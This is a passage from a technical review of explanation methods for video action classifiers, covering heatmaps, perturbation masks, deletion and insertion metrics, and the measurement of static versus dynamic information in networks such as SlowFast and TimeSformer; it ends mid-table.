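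Those negative values are a problem if the two components are meant to be shares of the original relevance, since the motion in part of a picture cannot have a negative share. Hiley and colleagues acknowledged that the components do not add up properly. Freezing the clips also changed the network's predictions. For the four pull-up frames they displayed, it predicted "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk". The subtraction therefore compares an explanation of "pull-ups" from a run where the network predicted that label with explanations of the same label from runs where it did not.

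In 2020, Hiley and colleagues criticised the earlier method for using this kind of unfamiliar input and for needing an extra run for every frame. Their replacement, selective relevance, works on an existing heatmap. It applies a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, along the time axis to measure how quickly the relevance of each location changes. It keeps the original relevance wherever the change exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. The extra step takes about a millisecond or less.

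They tested it on 1,010 human-action videos from UCF-101, using a C3D classifier that was 74% accurate. As a check, they measured how much of the highlighted area overlapped with optical flow. Filtering raised the overlap from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor maps and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM maps. It also removed about 90% of the relevance in the deep Taylor maps and 97% in the Grad-CAM maps. They took this as evidence that the network relied mostly on static context.

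The conclusion may be right for C3D, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Hiley and colleagues set the threshold at four standard deviations, and at most one in sixteen values in any set can lie that far from the mean, so the threshold will remove most of a map whatever the network does. They recommend tuning it for each task. Grad-CAM also has only two time steps, which leaves little change over time to detect.

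The filter also selects regions where relevance changes, which are not always the regions where motion matters to the classifier. A wheel spinning on the spot could stay equally relevant throughout because of its motion, and the filter would discard it. If a racket mattered only for its shape, relevance would still rise and fall along its path, so the filter would keep it. Optical flow cannot establish whether the classifier used motion because it shows only where things moved. Guided backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to pixels, had the most overlap with optical flow, at 47%. However, it agreed with Grad-CAM on under 1% of the relevant area, and the researchers doubted that it was faithful.

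### Maps from attention

Transformers compute attention weights during every prediction, so a heatmap made from those weights could take even less computation. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) uses the weights from the last layer of TimeSformer to produce both a spatial and a temporal explanation from one run. Averaging the weights over all attention heads (parallel sets of weights within the layer) gives a spatial score for each patch, and also averaging over the patches in a frame gives a temporal score for that frame.

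The raw maps flickered and spread over whole frames. To clean them up, Wang and Liu set a patch to zero if it scored below its frame's mean plus one standard deviation. They compared the raw and cleaned maps with LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked frames, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, here for eight segments of the clip. The test used 12,000 Kinetics-400 clips, 30 for each action.

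| Method | Faithfulness score | Monotonicity score | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw attention | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA, with threshold | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

The speed advantage is clear, but the quality scores are hard to interpret. For faithfulness, Wang and Liu masked 70% of the regions that a method rated important and measured how much the prediction changed. They write that a score near 1 means a large change, but their formula is 1 minus the average change, so a high score means a small one. If they used the formula as written, the ranking is reversed. That would also explain why thresholding improved the scores so much. If only the patches above the threshold count as important, masking 70% of them hides less of the clip and changes the prediction less.

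Monotonicity measures whether masking more of the important regions changes the prediction more. SHAP's negative score would mean that the prediction usually changed less as more of the clip was masked, which would be strange even for a random ranking. LIME's scores are for a different network, an image transformer that received single frames.

Using raw attention has more basic problems. Besides the problem of value vectors close to zero, some tokens are attention sinks, which draw heavy attention that their content doesn't warrant. Attention weights also don't depend on the label being explained, so STAA would produce the same map for "playing tennis" as for "playing badminton".

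Later methods answer the last objection by bringing gradients back in. Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen label's score and keep only positive products. They carry these through the layers, starting with a table R in which each token is relevant only to itself and updating it at each layer with

R ← R + ĀR

where Ā holds the products averaged over attention heads. Their version, Chefer-T, does this separately for attention within frames and attention between frames. It then multiplies each frame's spatial map by one number for that frame's importance. The result covers both space and time, but a frame's importance makes its whole map brighter or dimmer and does not identify which region mattered for its motion.

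Using gradients does not fix coarse timing either. *Emoception* (2026) applies a similar method to ViViT, a video transformer, to explain its predictions of changes in a player's excitement from game footage. The method produces one map for each slice of time and copies it to every frame in that slice.

### A successor for networks without attention

Some newer video classifiers don't use attention. One is VideoMamba, a state-space model that reads tokens one at a time and updates a running memory called the state. At each step, the old state shrinks by some amount and the new token adds to it. The shrinkage amounts are fixed for a given clip, so the final state is the sum of what each token added, reduced by all the shrinking that followed. If the state kept 90% of its content at every step, a token read ten steps before the end would retain 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original contribution.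 *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) converts these contributions into support for a label in a single forward pass. The sum is exact within each layer, but the conversion to label support is approximate because later layers transform the result.

Frame position has another effect on VideoMamba's heatmaps. The model reads the clip backwards as well as forwards, and the classifier uses the output from the end of the backward pass, just after the first frame. On 300 Kinetics-400 clips, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the first frame as the most important in 86.7% of cases. A version of relevance propagation for this kind of network did so in 67.0%, and READ in 28.0%. The rate expected by chance is about 6%, so READ reduces the bias toward the first frame but doesn't remove it.

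Trędowicz and colleagues also used instructional videos in which annotators had marked when each step took place. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on network size, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores and 18% to 37% for Layer-CAM. In tests that delete or insert the highlighted parts, READ was best at choosing frames on two of three datasets, but relevance propagation was better at choosing regions within frames on all three.

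### What a heatmap leaves out

Saha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to Video Swin, a transformer trained on Kinetics-400, and showed the heatmaps for two clips of people playing tennis. In one, the heatmap followed the moving rackets. In the other, it covered the court but not the players. They present the second map as a failure of the method and call for finer analysis over time. They also cite earlier findings that some attribution methods give similar maps for trained networks and networks with random weights. Because each map explains only one clip, a researcher would have to watch a great many to learn how a network recognizes tennis in general. Their alternative, Video-TCAV, tests the influence of chosen concepts on a whole class.

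However, the heatmap that highlighted the court may have been accurate, because a court is strong evidence of tennis. We cannot tell from the heatmap whether the explanation method failed or the network took a shortcut by relying on the court.

Even a perfectly faithful map would leave out part of the explanation. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) give the example of a kitchen robot that correctly recognizes "put-down plate". It may have recognized the plate and guessed the action, or recognized the downward movement and guessed the object. A classifier that relies on the plate will fail when a hand covers it, and one that relies on the movement will fail when someone puts down something else. A single map can look the same for both. To distinguish them, Vasu and colleagues compute separate masks for regions and frames, which requires altering the clip.

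Knowing that motion mattered would not tell us which motion did. For the clip of a hand picking up a cup, an ideal heatmap would highlight the hand and the cup around the moment of lifting, but it could highlight the same regions of the same frames when the clip is played backwards and the hand puts the cup down. A heatmap gives each place and moment a number, but direction is a relation between moments. Animating the heatmap does not solve this. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) examines Grad-CAM maps of heart ultrasound over time but leaves open whether their changes reflect the heart's motion or unstable explanations.

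The best defence of heatmaps is that many practical questions are about where in the frame a classifier finds its evidence, not which change over time it relies on. A map may reveal that a classifier depends on a watermark or a crowd, even if it shows nothing about motion. Elsharkawi and colleagues built a test for this from 200 football clips. They marked the players and objects that define each event, such as the person taking a throw-in, and looser cues such as the referee's signal. They then applied Chefer-T to specialised football models, including MatchVision and SoccerMaster. The models classified events well, but none exceeded 50% on the measures of overlap between the maps and the marked regions, even with the loosest cues.

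That is a useful warning about models that might recognize a goal from the celebrations. But it depends on Chefer-T being faithful, because an inaccurate heatmap of a sound model would also score badly. A more direct test would be to hide the celebrations and run the model again.

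## Removing parts of a clip to see what a classifier needs

Hiding the celebrations and running the model again is an example of removal-based explanation. The researcher hides part of a clip, records how the score for a label changes, and repeats this with other parts until there are enough results for a heatmap. This requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any design, though it usually takes hundreds of runs per clip. Each result also shows directly how the network responded to a change in its input. However, the researcher has to replace the hidden pixels with something, and the network responds to the replacement too.

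### Patches that follow movement

The simplest version, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for images, slides a grey square across the picture and records the classifier's score at each position. For video, the square can extend through several frames to form a box. But the box stays in one place, so it hides a moving diver for only a few frames. The score may hardly fall, even if the classifier depends on the diver.

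*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) moves the occluding patch with whatever it covers. For clips of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, the method places a point every 8 pixels in the first frame, 196 in total, and centres a patch of 16 by 16 pixels on each. It then uses optical flow to move each point from frame to frame, so the patch traces a curved tube through the clip.

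One patch may cover only the diver's arm, so the method also groups patches that move alike. It lists a point's movements between successive frames as one long vector, u, and compares two points by

u · u′ / (|u| |u′|)

which is 1 when they move in the same directions throughout. It then hides each patch together with the three whose movements are most similar. A faster version estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead of running the network again. On a 3D network called R3D, the full method took 0.73 seconds per clip and the faster one 0.30.

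Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that tracking from the first frame works badly for objects that appear later and for videos with cuts. It also gives an object the same importance in every frame, so the map may show that the diver mattered but not when.

### The smallest part that is enough

Hiding one thing at a time can miss redundant evidence, as in the juggling clip where any frame was enough. Another approach is to look for a small part of the clip that is sufficient by itself. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues adapted a method for images to turn this search into an optimisation problem. They called the method STEP, and developed and tested it further in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021).

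STEP uses a mask, M, which gives every pixel in every frame a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with a blurred version, and values in between mix the two. If X is the clip and B is a blurred copy, the network receives

M ⊗ X = M · X + (1 − M) · B

The aim is a small mask that keeps the probability of the label, Φ, high. One way to express this is to minimise

λ‖M‖₁ − Φ(M ⊗ X)

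where ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets the penalty for size. It is hard to find a λ that balances the two aims, so Li and colleagues fix the fraction of the clip that the mask may keep, v, and look for the mask of that size with the highest probability. They can then repeat the search to find the smallest v at which the probability passes a chosen threshold.

To enforce the size limit, they sort the mask's values from largest to smallest and compare them with a template, rᵥ, in which the first fraction v of the values are ones and the rest are zeros:

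L_S(M) = ‖sort(M) − rᵥ‖²

Suppose the mask has ten values and may keep 20% of the clip. The template is then two ones followed by eight zeros. A mask with values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and seven zeros has a penalty of 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.26. The penalty is zero only when two values are 1 and the rest are 0.

This term controls how much of the clip the mask keeps, but not which parts. The optimiser can therefore produce a mask of scattered fragments that happen to trigger the network, much like adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool it. The mask may also keep a large area of one frame and almost nothing of the next. The earlier method was designed for single images, so it smoothed each mask within a frame but did not connect masks across frames.

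Li and colleagues add a term that does. They take an ellipsoid, K, that covers a small area over several frames (11 by 11 pixels by 7 frames in 2020), and average the mask's values inside it at many positions in the clip. They then apply the same sorting penalty to these averages:

L_K(M) = ‖sort(M ∗ K) − r_βv‖²

Here M ∗ K stands for the averages, and β corrects for the way averaging changes their number. An average can reach 1 only if the mask is 1 throughout the ellipsoid. Keeping a patch in a single frame gives an average of about a quarter at most, so the penalty pushes the mask to keep the same area in neighbouring frames. Several overlapping ellipsoids can form a tube that follows a moving object. The full method minimises

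λ₁L_S(M) + λ₂L_K(M) − Φ(M ⊗ X)

The 2020 experiments used R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, and VGG16LSTM, which extracts features from each frame separately and passes them in order to a recurrent network. The test videos came from UCF101-24, a set of human-action videos with boxes drawn around the people. For R(2+1)D, the smoothness term raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell in or near a box from 47.6% to 56.7%. For VGG16LSTM, the share rose from 47.2% to 52.7%, but ordinary Gaussian smoothing over time did slightly better, at 54.3%.

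Without the smoothness term, R(2+1)D's masks kept more of the first and last frames. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault that smoothing corrects, but tests by Anders and colleagues suggested that C3D did rely on the ends of a clip. If R(2+1)D does the same, smoothing could make its maps look better but reflect the model less faithfully.

The method can also measure how much of a clip a network needs. To keep its original probability, R(2+1)D needed on average 6.4% of each clip when naming kitchen objects and 17.0% on UCF101-24, while VGG16LSTM needed 15.7% and 28.0% respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network needs some visible content in most frames, because a nearly empty frame contributes almost no features. The rest of each clip was blurred rather than removed, so the networks could still use its colours and large shapes.

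### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often test a heatmap by removing parts of the clip, from most to least important according to the heatmap. The deletion score is the classifier's average output over these steps. Lower is better because removing the right parts should make the output fall quickly. The insertion score is the average output as the parts are restored in the same order to an empty or blurred clip, so higher is better because the output should rise quickly.

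Suppose a clip has four parts, which a heatmap ranks A, B, C, D, and the network outputs 0.9 for the full clip. Removing the parts one at a time in that order lowers the output to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The deletion score is the average of these outputs, 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Adding the parts back in the same order raises the output to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, so the insertion score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. A heatmap with the opposite ranking would score 0.575 for deletion and 0.425 for insertion. Many studies report insertion minus deletion, which is 0.6 for the first heatmap and −0.15 for the second.

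The scores depend on the clip as well as the map. In the juggling clip, the output stays at 1 until all 16 frames are removed and returns to 1 as soon as any frame is restored. Every ranking of the frames therefore gets 15/16 for deletion and 1 for insertion, so the test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one.

These tests also check only the ranking of the attributions, not their size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, some check whether the attributions add up to the change in the network's output, but methods designed to produce attributions that add up pass that test automatically.

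### Are the scores themselves reliable?

In 2021, Li and colleagues noticed that different versions of these scores ranked the same explanation methods differently, and that some ranked random maps above real ones. They proposed a test based on the assumptions that a reasonable method's map should beat a random map on the same clip, and that methods should rank similarly from clip to clip.

For each pair of clips, p and q, they computed the rank correlation, ρ, between the scores of the methods on the two clips. They then took a weighted average over all pairs:

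α = Σ wₚw_q ρ(p, q) / Σ wₚw_q

The weight wₚ is the share of methods that beat the random map on clip p, so it is 0.8 if four of five methods do. α is 1 when a scoring system ranks the methods identically on every clip, and near 0 when its rankings are unrelated from clip to clip.

Li and colleagues tested random maps, Grad-CAM and four methods based on pixel gradients. Deletion was much less reliable than insertion. In one example, they deleted 20% of the pixels at random from one copy of a clip and Grad-CAM's top 20% from another. The randomly damaged copy was easier for a person to recognise, but the classifier's probability fell further for it. They concluded that scattered holes act like adversarial inputs, and used only insertion from then on.

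Uchiyama and colleagues' results for R3D on UCF101 fit this account. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the clip and produces scattered maps, had the best deletion score (0.058) and the worst insertion score (0.357). Grad-CAM, which produces broad blobs, had the worst deletion score (0.206) but the second-best insertion score (0.632). The two scores would not rank the methods so differently if both measured only faithfulness.

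However, α measures only consistency, so a score can pass even if its ranking is wrong. An insertion score that always favoured large, unbroken regions would pass because it would rank the methods in the same order on every clip. Li and colleagues observe that continuous maps score higher, and suggest that this is because restoring a continuous region stimulates the network sooner. On Something-Something-V2, where the labels depend on motion, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 for R(2+1)D and STEP only 0.39, although Grad-CAM had just two time steps for the 16 frames. They infer that the network relies on regions that are continuous in space and time, but the score's preference for such regions could also explain the result.

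The same concern applies to the smoothness term. It raised STEP's insertion score for R(2+1)D from 0.761 to 0.805 on UCF101-24 and from 0.448 to 0.520 on kitchen objects, but made little difference for a recurrent network. Smoother masks may be more faithful to R(2+1)D, or they may score higher only because of how the test works.

Control maps that ignore the network show how well a map can score without any information about the classifier. Trędowicz and colleagues included a map that always highlights the centre of the picture. On Something-Something-V2, it scored 0.101 for insertion minus deletion within frames, compared with −0.031 for random maps and 0.205 for integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. Assuming that the action was in the centre was therefore enough to get about half the score of integrated gradients.

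What replaces the removed parts also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which compares explanation methods for images, used two replacements in its tests because earlier work had found that scores were sensitive to such settings.

### How image methods carry over to video

REVEX, a framework by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, breaks a removal-based method into a series of choices: how to divide the clip, how many regions to hide at once, how many runs to make, what to put in place of the hidden regions, and how to turn the outputs into importance scores. Separating these choices let the researchers adapt six existing methods to video and compare them under similar conditions.

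Four of the six methods divide the clip into about 200 superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They extend through time, so a red shirt can form one region across several frames. RISE uses a grid with 4 divisions in time and 7 by 7 in space, and the adapted form of Zeiler and Fergus's method slides a box through the clip. All six methods replace the removed parts with a blurred version of the video.

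The methods also differ in how they calculate importance. LIME hides about half the regions at random, repeats this 1,000 times, and fits a linear model to predict the classifier's output based on which regions were visible. If showing the racket adds 0.3 to the output on average, regardless of what else is visible, its region gets a weight of about 0.3. RISE scores each region by averaging the outputs from the runs in which it was visible. Kernel SHAP hides varying numbers of regions to estimate Shapley values.

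Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested the methods on TimeSformer and two convolutional networks, TANet and TPN. They used 30 clips from each of three datasets: Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D, a collection of everyday activities filmed with fixed cameras. All three networks had classified every clip correctly. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for TANet, TPN and TimeSformer, in that order.

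| Method | What each run hides | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About half the regions | 0.17, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.81 |
| RISE | About half the grid | 0.22, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP | Varying numbers of regions | 0.22, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.72, 0.69, 0.74 |
| Leave-one-out | One region | 0.31, 0.24, 0.33 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.72 |
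| Sliding box | One box | 0.38, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.64 |
| Keep-one | All regions but one | 0.43, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.46, 0.59 |
| Adaptive occlusion | Patches that follow movement | 0.37, 0.35, 0.49 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.66 |
| Saliency Tubes | Nothing (single run) | 0.22, 0.17, n/a | 0.72, 0.71, n/a |
| Grad-CAM | Nothing (single run) | 0.32, 0.20, n/a | 0.64, 0.69, n/a |

LIME did best on all three networks. Keep-one did worst, probably because a clip that is blurred except for one region is too unlike ordinary video for the network to recognise anything. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that Kernel SHAP had the same problem, since many of its runs hid more than half the clip. Kernel SHAP's mathematical guarantees apply equally to the network's outputs for these unrealistic clips and for realistic ones.

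The best method differed on other measures. RISE did best on average drop, which dims the regions that the map scores as less important and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. Its losses were 3.1%, 6.1% and 0.8%, compared with 20.5%, 31.9% and 11.2% for LIME. But a map that is fairly bright everywhere barely changes the clip, so it can do well on this measure without identifying which regions matter.

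Adaptive occlusion did much worse here than in tests by its inventors, Uchiyama and colleagues. They reported a score of 0.489 for insertion minus deletion on UCF101 with R3D, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.426, a fixed box at 0.424 and STEP at 0.414. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, STEP was often the best. The networks, clips and fillings differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a method's rank in one paper is clearly poor evidence of how it will do elsewhere. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also scored the maps with the same kind of blur that their six methods had used to make them, which may have given those methods an advantage.

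### Leaving frames out without replacing them

Price and Damen calculated the Shapley value of each frame in a clip. They avoided the filling problem by using networks that accept clips of different lengths, so they could remove whole frames without replacing them. Their version of TRN has separate modules for one frame, two frames and so on up to eight, and averages over these sizes to get the final score. When a frame is removed, the network scores the clip from the remaining frames. For a clip with no frames, they used each label's frequency in the training data as its score.

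In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the two frames with the highest values were the first, which showed the cupboard open, and the one in which the door had just shut. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted only the first frame. For actions labelled "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most because they ruled out a similar label in which the person pulls the plug straight out again.

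Price and Damen then discarded four of the eight frames in each clip, starting with those that the method being tested scored lowest for the correct label. Accuracy rose by 20% with Shapley values, 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with integrated gradients. This procedure would not work in a deployed classifier because it requires knowing the correct label in advance, but all three methods had the same advantage.

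The approach suits networks like TRN, which process frames separately before comparing them. A 3D network mixes neighbouring frames from its first layer, so Price and Damen suggest using short clips as the parts for these networks instead of frames. A value for a whole frame also cannot show where in the picture the evidence was.

In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied similar averaging to detectors, which find actions in long videos and predict when each one starts and ends. They started with an input of average features and restored the real features one moment at a time, in random order, averaging the results over 32 orders. As the theory of redundancy predicts, a moment contributed more when its neighbours were missing. They compared this method with integrated gradients, which restores all moments gradually and together. For a detector called TriDet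 on kitchen videos, they correlated the total attribution of a stretch of video with the change in the label's score when they removed that stretch. This correlation, which tests the size of the attributions as well as their order, was 0.71 for their method and 0.62 for integrated gradients.

Lan and colleagues also removed the video just inside the predicted start or end of an action. The fall in the label's score was almost unrelated to how far the boundary moved, with rank correlations between −0.30 and 0.08 across the detectors and datasets they analysed. A heatmap that explains why a detector reported a dive may therefore not explain why it placed the start of the dive where it did.

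### What goes in the gap

Networks learn from real footage, so their behaviour on black squares, blurred patches or frozen scenes may be a poor guide to how they process ordinary clips. When replacing part of a clip lowers the score, the network may have lost evidence it needed or may be reacting to the replacement. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that black patches disrupted recognition whichever region they covered, so they chose blur with soft edges.

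Replacing frames in a video also changes its motion. Suppose a hand lifts a cup between frames 6 and 11, and a researcher replaces frames 7 to 10 with copies of frame 6. Each frame is still a real image, but the hand and cup now stay still for four frames, then jump to their final position. If the classifier's score falls, the cause could be the missing images, the missing movement or the jump.

Other replacements may leave the motion in place, as when a blurred hand can still be seen rising. In adaptive occlusion, a grey patch that follows a diver hides the diver's appearance but still shows the path of the dive. A network that recognises diving from that path might still give diving a similar score, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had not been using the diver at all.

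| Replacement | What the network can still use | What the replacement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey patch | The surroundings, and the object's path if the patch follows it | Hard edges and sudden changes in brightness |
| Blur | Colours, large shapes and broad movements | Soft areas that are rare in real footage |
| Frozen frame | The scene and most of the objects | A pause and then a jump |
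| Fewer frames | The remaining pictures in their original order | Faster apparent movement |
| Footage from another video | The rest of the original clip | New content and abrupt joins |

Some researchers have tried to make the replacement more realistic. The faster version of adaptive occlusion fills each hole using the average and spread of the surrounding pixels. On UCF101 with R3D, this raised its insertion score from 0.566 to 0.621 and lowered its deletion score from 0.224 to 0.193. When Lan and colleagues tested their attributions, they replaced moments with features from videos that did not contain the action. This keeps the features realistic, but the resulting sequence may still be one that no real video would produce.

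Another option is to train the network on the altered clips so that they are no longer unfamiliar. In 2021, Li and colleagues kept only the pixels that each method ranked most important, from 5% to 90% of each UCF101-24 clip, and retrained R(2+1)D from scratch. STEP's pixels gave the highest accuracy, with the clearest lead at 5% and 10%. Those pixels therefore contain enough information to learn the actions, but the original network may have used different ones.

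### Comparing explanations with people and known answers

The pointing game measures how well a heatmap matches what people consider important, which may differ from what the classifier uses. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box someone drew around the relevant person or object. In Gaya-Morey and colleagues' tests, the sliding box had the best result, 53% on TPN, although its deletion and insertion scores were among the worst. With only 30 clips, that was 16 hits, five more than the next-best method.

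The pointing game measures plausibility, so it can penalise a faithful map. For cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which is good evidence of cricket but counted as a miss because it lay outside the box around the bowler. Li and colleagues also found that the most important region in a basketball clip could be the backboard. Gaya-Morey and colleagues therefore recommend the pointing game for checking whether a network uses the regions its developers want it to use, but not for comparing explanation methods.

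Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that their maps are easy for users to understand, but they base this on example pictures and computed scores rather than experiments with users. A direct test would show people a network's heatmaps and ask them to predict its answers on new clips. This would measure the heatmaps' usefulness but not their faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

Researchers could check faithfulness more strongly by training a classifier on clips in which a small mark in a few frames determines the label, confirming that the classifier fails without the mark, and seeing whether a heatmap highlights it. In 2020, Li and colleagues ran a weaker test of this kind by joining part of a kitchen action to neighbouring footage that did not show it. The most important frame fell within the action in 47% of STEP's maps for R(2+1)D, up from 34% without the smoothness term. For VGG16LSTM,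 the figure was 49%, compared with 57% for a method designed for recurrent networks. The test was weaker because Li and colleagues knew where the action was, but not whether the networks had relied on it or on the kitchen around it.

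## Controlled clips that test whether a network uses motion or appearance

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on the act of cooking or on the kitchen by building clips in which only one of them changes. If the classifier predicts the same label after the kitchen changes, the original kitchen was not essential. This method doesn't require a heatmap, and its results apply to a whole dataset instead of one video.

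At first, researchers removed the motion or the scenery and measured how much accuracy was left. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) cite several such tests in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*. Vu and colleagues predicted actions from static scenes in 2014, and He and colleagues tried in 2016 to recognise human actions without the humans. Ilic and colleagues did the opposite in 2022, testing whether a network can recognise actions when appearance provides no clues. Two simpler tests are still in use. Shuffling a clip's frames keeps every picture but destroys the order, and freezing the clip leaves only static information.

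All these tests measure the accuracy of the whole network, so they don't show how much static or dynamic information a given layer holds.

### Pairs of clips that share one factor

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), the original version of the same study, introduced a way to measure this. Software repaints a video in one of four artistic styles, changing its colours, brightness and texture but not its movement. Two copies of a video in different styles form a dynamic pair, because they share their movement but not their surface appearance. Two copies in the same style, one with its frames in random order, form a static pair.

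Kowal and colleagues run both clips of each pair through the network and record the response of every unit. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its response is the channel's activation averaged over the whole clip. They then correlate each unit's responses to the first clips with its responses to the second clips. For example, a unit that responds to green has a high correlation over static pairs, because shuffling preserves the greens, and a low correlation over dynamic pairs, because restyling changes them.

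For a layer with N units, let z₁(i) and z₂(i) be unit i's responses to the two clips of a pair that share factor F. The layer's score for that factor is the average correlation:

S_F = (1/N) Σ Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var z₁(i) · Var z₂(i))

A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

share of F = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)]

The third score compares identical clips, so it is always 1. The printed formula has a sum where the formula here has an average, but only an average gives 1 for identical clips. Multiplying a share by N gives the estimated number of units that encode the factor.

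The correlation is a proxy for mutual information. This is justified if the two responses follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), because zero correlation then means they share no information. Real responses may not fit that assumption. For example, many networks set negative values to zero, which skews the distribution. When the assumption fails, correlation can miss some kinds of dependence.

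For one Kinetics-trained network, Kowal and colleagues report shares of 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic. Inverting the formula gives average correlations of about 0.95 and 0.37. If restyling had reduced the second correlation to zero, the dynamic share would still have been about 16%. The shares are therefore useful for comparing networks, but 21.4% does not mean that about a fifth of the units detect motion.

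A second measure classifies each unit separately, with a correlation threshold of 0.5 because that is halfway between no correlation and perfect correlation. A unit is static if only its static correlation exceeds 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic correlation does, joint if both do, and residual if neither does.

### Which networks and datasets lean static

Kowal and colleagues applied the method to classifiers trained on Kinetics-400, with 0.6 million to 122 million parameters. Nearly all the single-stream networks, including TimeSformer, encoded more static than dynamic information. I3D extends an image network's 2D filters into 3D filters that span time, but these apparently added little, since its dynamic share was about the same as that of C2D, whose filters don't extend through time.

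SlowFast was more balanced. It has a slow branch that receives a few widely spaced frames and a fast branch that receives many more, with connections that carry features from the fast branch to the slow one. In a version whose slow branch received four frames, 24.2% of that branch's last layer was dynamic, compared with 21.6% when the slow branch was trained alone. The fast branch contained many purely dynamic units, both within SlowFast and when trained alone, while the other single-stream networks had almost none. This difference persisted at thresholds up to 0.8.

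Networks that outline moving objects showed a similar pattern. MATNet, which has connections from its motion stream to its appearance stream, had more dynamic units than two other networks and was better at outlining camouflaged animals, which are hard to see until they move. Training data mattered as well as architecture. A retrained MATNet scored 67.3 for overlap with the true outlines, but 54.7 without one of its training datasets.

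The training data affected classifiers too. Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive that differ by as little as one rotation or flip, and its designers intended it to have no static shortcuts. The table gives the static and dynamic percentage shares for the last layer of each SlowFast branch when the branches were trained separately. The two versions of the study report different figures for Something-Something-V2.

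| Training data | Slow branch alone (static, dynamic) | Fast branch alone (static, dynamic) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4, 21.4 | 30.9, 27.3 |
| Diving48 | 34.0, 23.1 | 27.3, 23.8 |
| Something-Something-V2, original version | 30.7, 28.2 | 21.9, 31.6 |
| Something-Something-V2, extended version | 32.6, 23.6 | 23.0, 28.5 |

Training on Diving48 produced about as much dynamic information as training on Kinetics. Training on Something-Something-V2 produced more, although in the extended version the slow branch scored only half a point higher than it did with Diving48. Kowal and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they trained and tested both branches on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell little on Kinetics and Diving48 but much more on Something-Something-V2. They conclude that Something-Something-V2 is the better test of dynamics, which fits TimeSformer's large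 gain on that dataset from attention between frames.

This doesn't mean that one frame is enough to identify a dive, because a shuffled clip still shows every pose the diver passed through, and a network could use those poses without knowing their order. Kowal and colleagues define dynamic information as anything that requires several frames, but their static pairs remove only the frame order. Evidence such as "the door is open in one frame and shut in another" remains after shuffling, so the method counts it as static.

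In the other kind of pair, restyling leaves outlines mostly intact, so a unit that responds to the shape of a horse can score as dynamic without detecting any movement. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge in the extended version that motion and appearance cannot be fully separated, because anything that reveals an object's motion also reveals its edges.

### From encoding to use

As with a probe, finding motion information in a layer does not show that the network's decision depends on it, so researchers also block attention between frames or switch off units. Kowal and colleagues switched off units in the last layer of a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something-V2. Removing 70% of the dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the same share of static units. This is evidence that the network uses dynamic information, but it comes from only one network, on the dataset where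 dynamics should matter most.

The extended version also tests whether the measurement can improve training. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. StaticDropout switches off static units more often. Every 30 training steps, it compares each unit's responses to the training videos and to shuffled copies, and calculates a correlation Sᵢ. The probability of choosing unit i is

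pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sₖ)

A unit with a correlation of 1 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a unit with a correlation of 0. The table shows results for a 50-layer 3D network on Something-Something-V2 and on Something-Else, which rearranges the same videos so that objects used in an action during training never appear with that action in the test.

| Dropout | Something-Something-V2: accuracy, dynamic units (%) | Something-Else: accuracy, dynamic units (%) |
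|---|---|---|
| None | 54.18, 10.7 | 49.43, 4.6 |
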